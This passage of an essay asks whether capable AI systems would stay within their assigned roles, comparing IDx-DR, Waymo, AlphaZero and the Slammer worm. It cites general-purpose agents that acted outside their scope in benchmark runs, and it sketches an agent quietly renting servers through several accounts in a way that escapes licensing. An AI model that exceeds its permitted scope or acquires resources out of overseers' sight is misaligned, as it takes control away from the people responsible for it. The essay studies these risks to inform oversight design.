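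| IDx-DR | Process photographs of patients outside the approved group | Its design and its authorized use | The maker changed the software with FDA review, for the same use |
| Waymo's cars | Drive on many similar roads elsewhere | A permit, enforced through the cars' design | Waymo applied and regulators agreed |
| Slammer | Nothing on machines without the flaw | The supply of vulnerable machines and network capacity | Owners could shrink the supply by repairing their machines |

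In the five cases other than Slammer, the system did nothing to move beyond its niche. People handled the expansion, as Renaissance did when it opened new funds because its best trading algorithms couldn't use more money. None of the five systems had a general goal, such as keeping a city supplied with water, that it could have advanced by acquiring more computing power or money.

### What staying put proves about a system that couldn't leave

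A chess engine would stay in its niche even if capable AI systems always expanded beyond their roles. The fact that chess engines have existed for decades without taking over a power station is therefore not evidence about whether a capable AI would stay in its role.

Such cases add little evidence that capable systems stay in their niches. Suppose we consider two hypotheses equally likely: that systems able to leave their niches always stay, and that half of them leave. We then observe five systems that stayed, each with only a 2 per cent chance of having been able to leave. Under the second hypothesis, each had a 99 per cent chance of staying, so there was a 95 per cent chance that all five would stay. Our confidence that capable systems always stay should therefore rise only from 50 to 51 per cent.

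If we had instead watched one system that could definitely have left its role, and it had stayed, our confidence should rise to 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, but we can learn more from one relevant case than from several famous irrelevant ones. The general-purpose agents that acted outside their scope in about a fifth of benchmark runs are a much closer comparison, even though those tests put them under unusual pressure.

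The designed limits might still be useful for a capable system. Engineers could restrict a general model in the water system to sending pump settings within a safe range, which would give it only slightly more ways to act on the world than a chess engine has. But they would lose much of what makes a general model useful, including its ability to write reports, search for faults and talk to repair crews. AlphaZero's designers gave up nothing by letting it produce only moves, because moves were all they wanted.

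### What the legal cases do show

Waymo the company is a better comparison for a capable AI system than its cars are. The company can plan years ahead and could send cars beyond its permitted area, where they would earn money, yet it applied for permission to expand and waited. The law can therefore restrain a capable organization that has a strong reason to grow.

Waymo's taxis are easier to confine for several reasons. The boundary is a line on a map, so a taxi on the wrong side of it is easy to see. Regulators can also find the company and revoke its permit. To use invented figures, suppose Waymo earns $100 million a year in its permitted area and could earn another $10 million by operating illegally next door. If it had a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing a year's permitted income, the expected loss would be about $20 million, twice the gain. Waymo also has a lawful way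 to get the extra territory, which makes breaking the rules even less attractive.

An AI agent that rents servers through a series of accounts has none of these features. Nobody may notice the rental, the agent has no permit of its own, and a regulator can fine only the people responsible for it. Licensing could still work if the penalties led those people to control the agent's access, as California requires manufacturers to build the boundary into their cars. But certifying that a car can't leave an area is much easier than certifying that a general agent can't find a way around its restrictions.

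The legal cases also show that a boundary can be well enforced without being permanent. The FDA's review kept IDx-DR's intended use the same through changes to its software. Waymo's boundary has moved repeatedly, always with permission, and the company is asking for permission to expand further. Both systems followed their rules, but Waymo's clearly did not stay in its original niche, because many people wanted the service.

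Getting permission to expand also takes time. The latest enlargement of Waymo's California service took nearly nine months from the DMV's approval to the CPUC's. Officials can shrink the area much faster, because new state rules require a fleet to start leaving or avoiding a place within two minutes of an emergency message. Two minutes is quick for traffic, but at its initial rate the Slammer worm could have multiplied about 18,000-fold in that time. A limit on software that can copy itself therefore has to be in place before anyone sees the software spreading.
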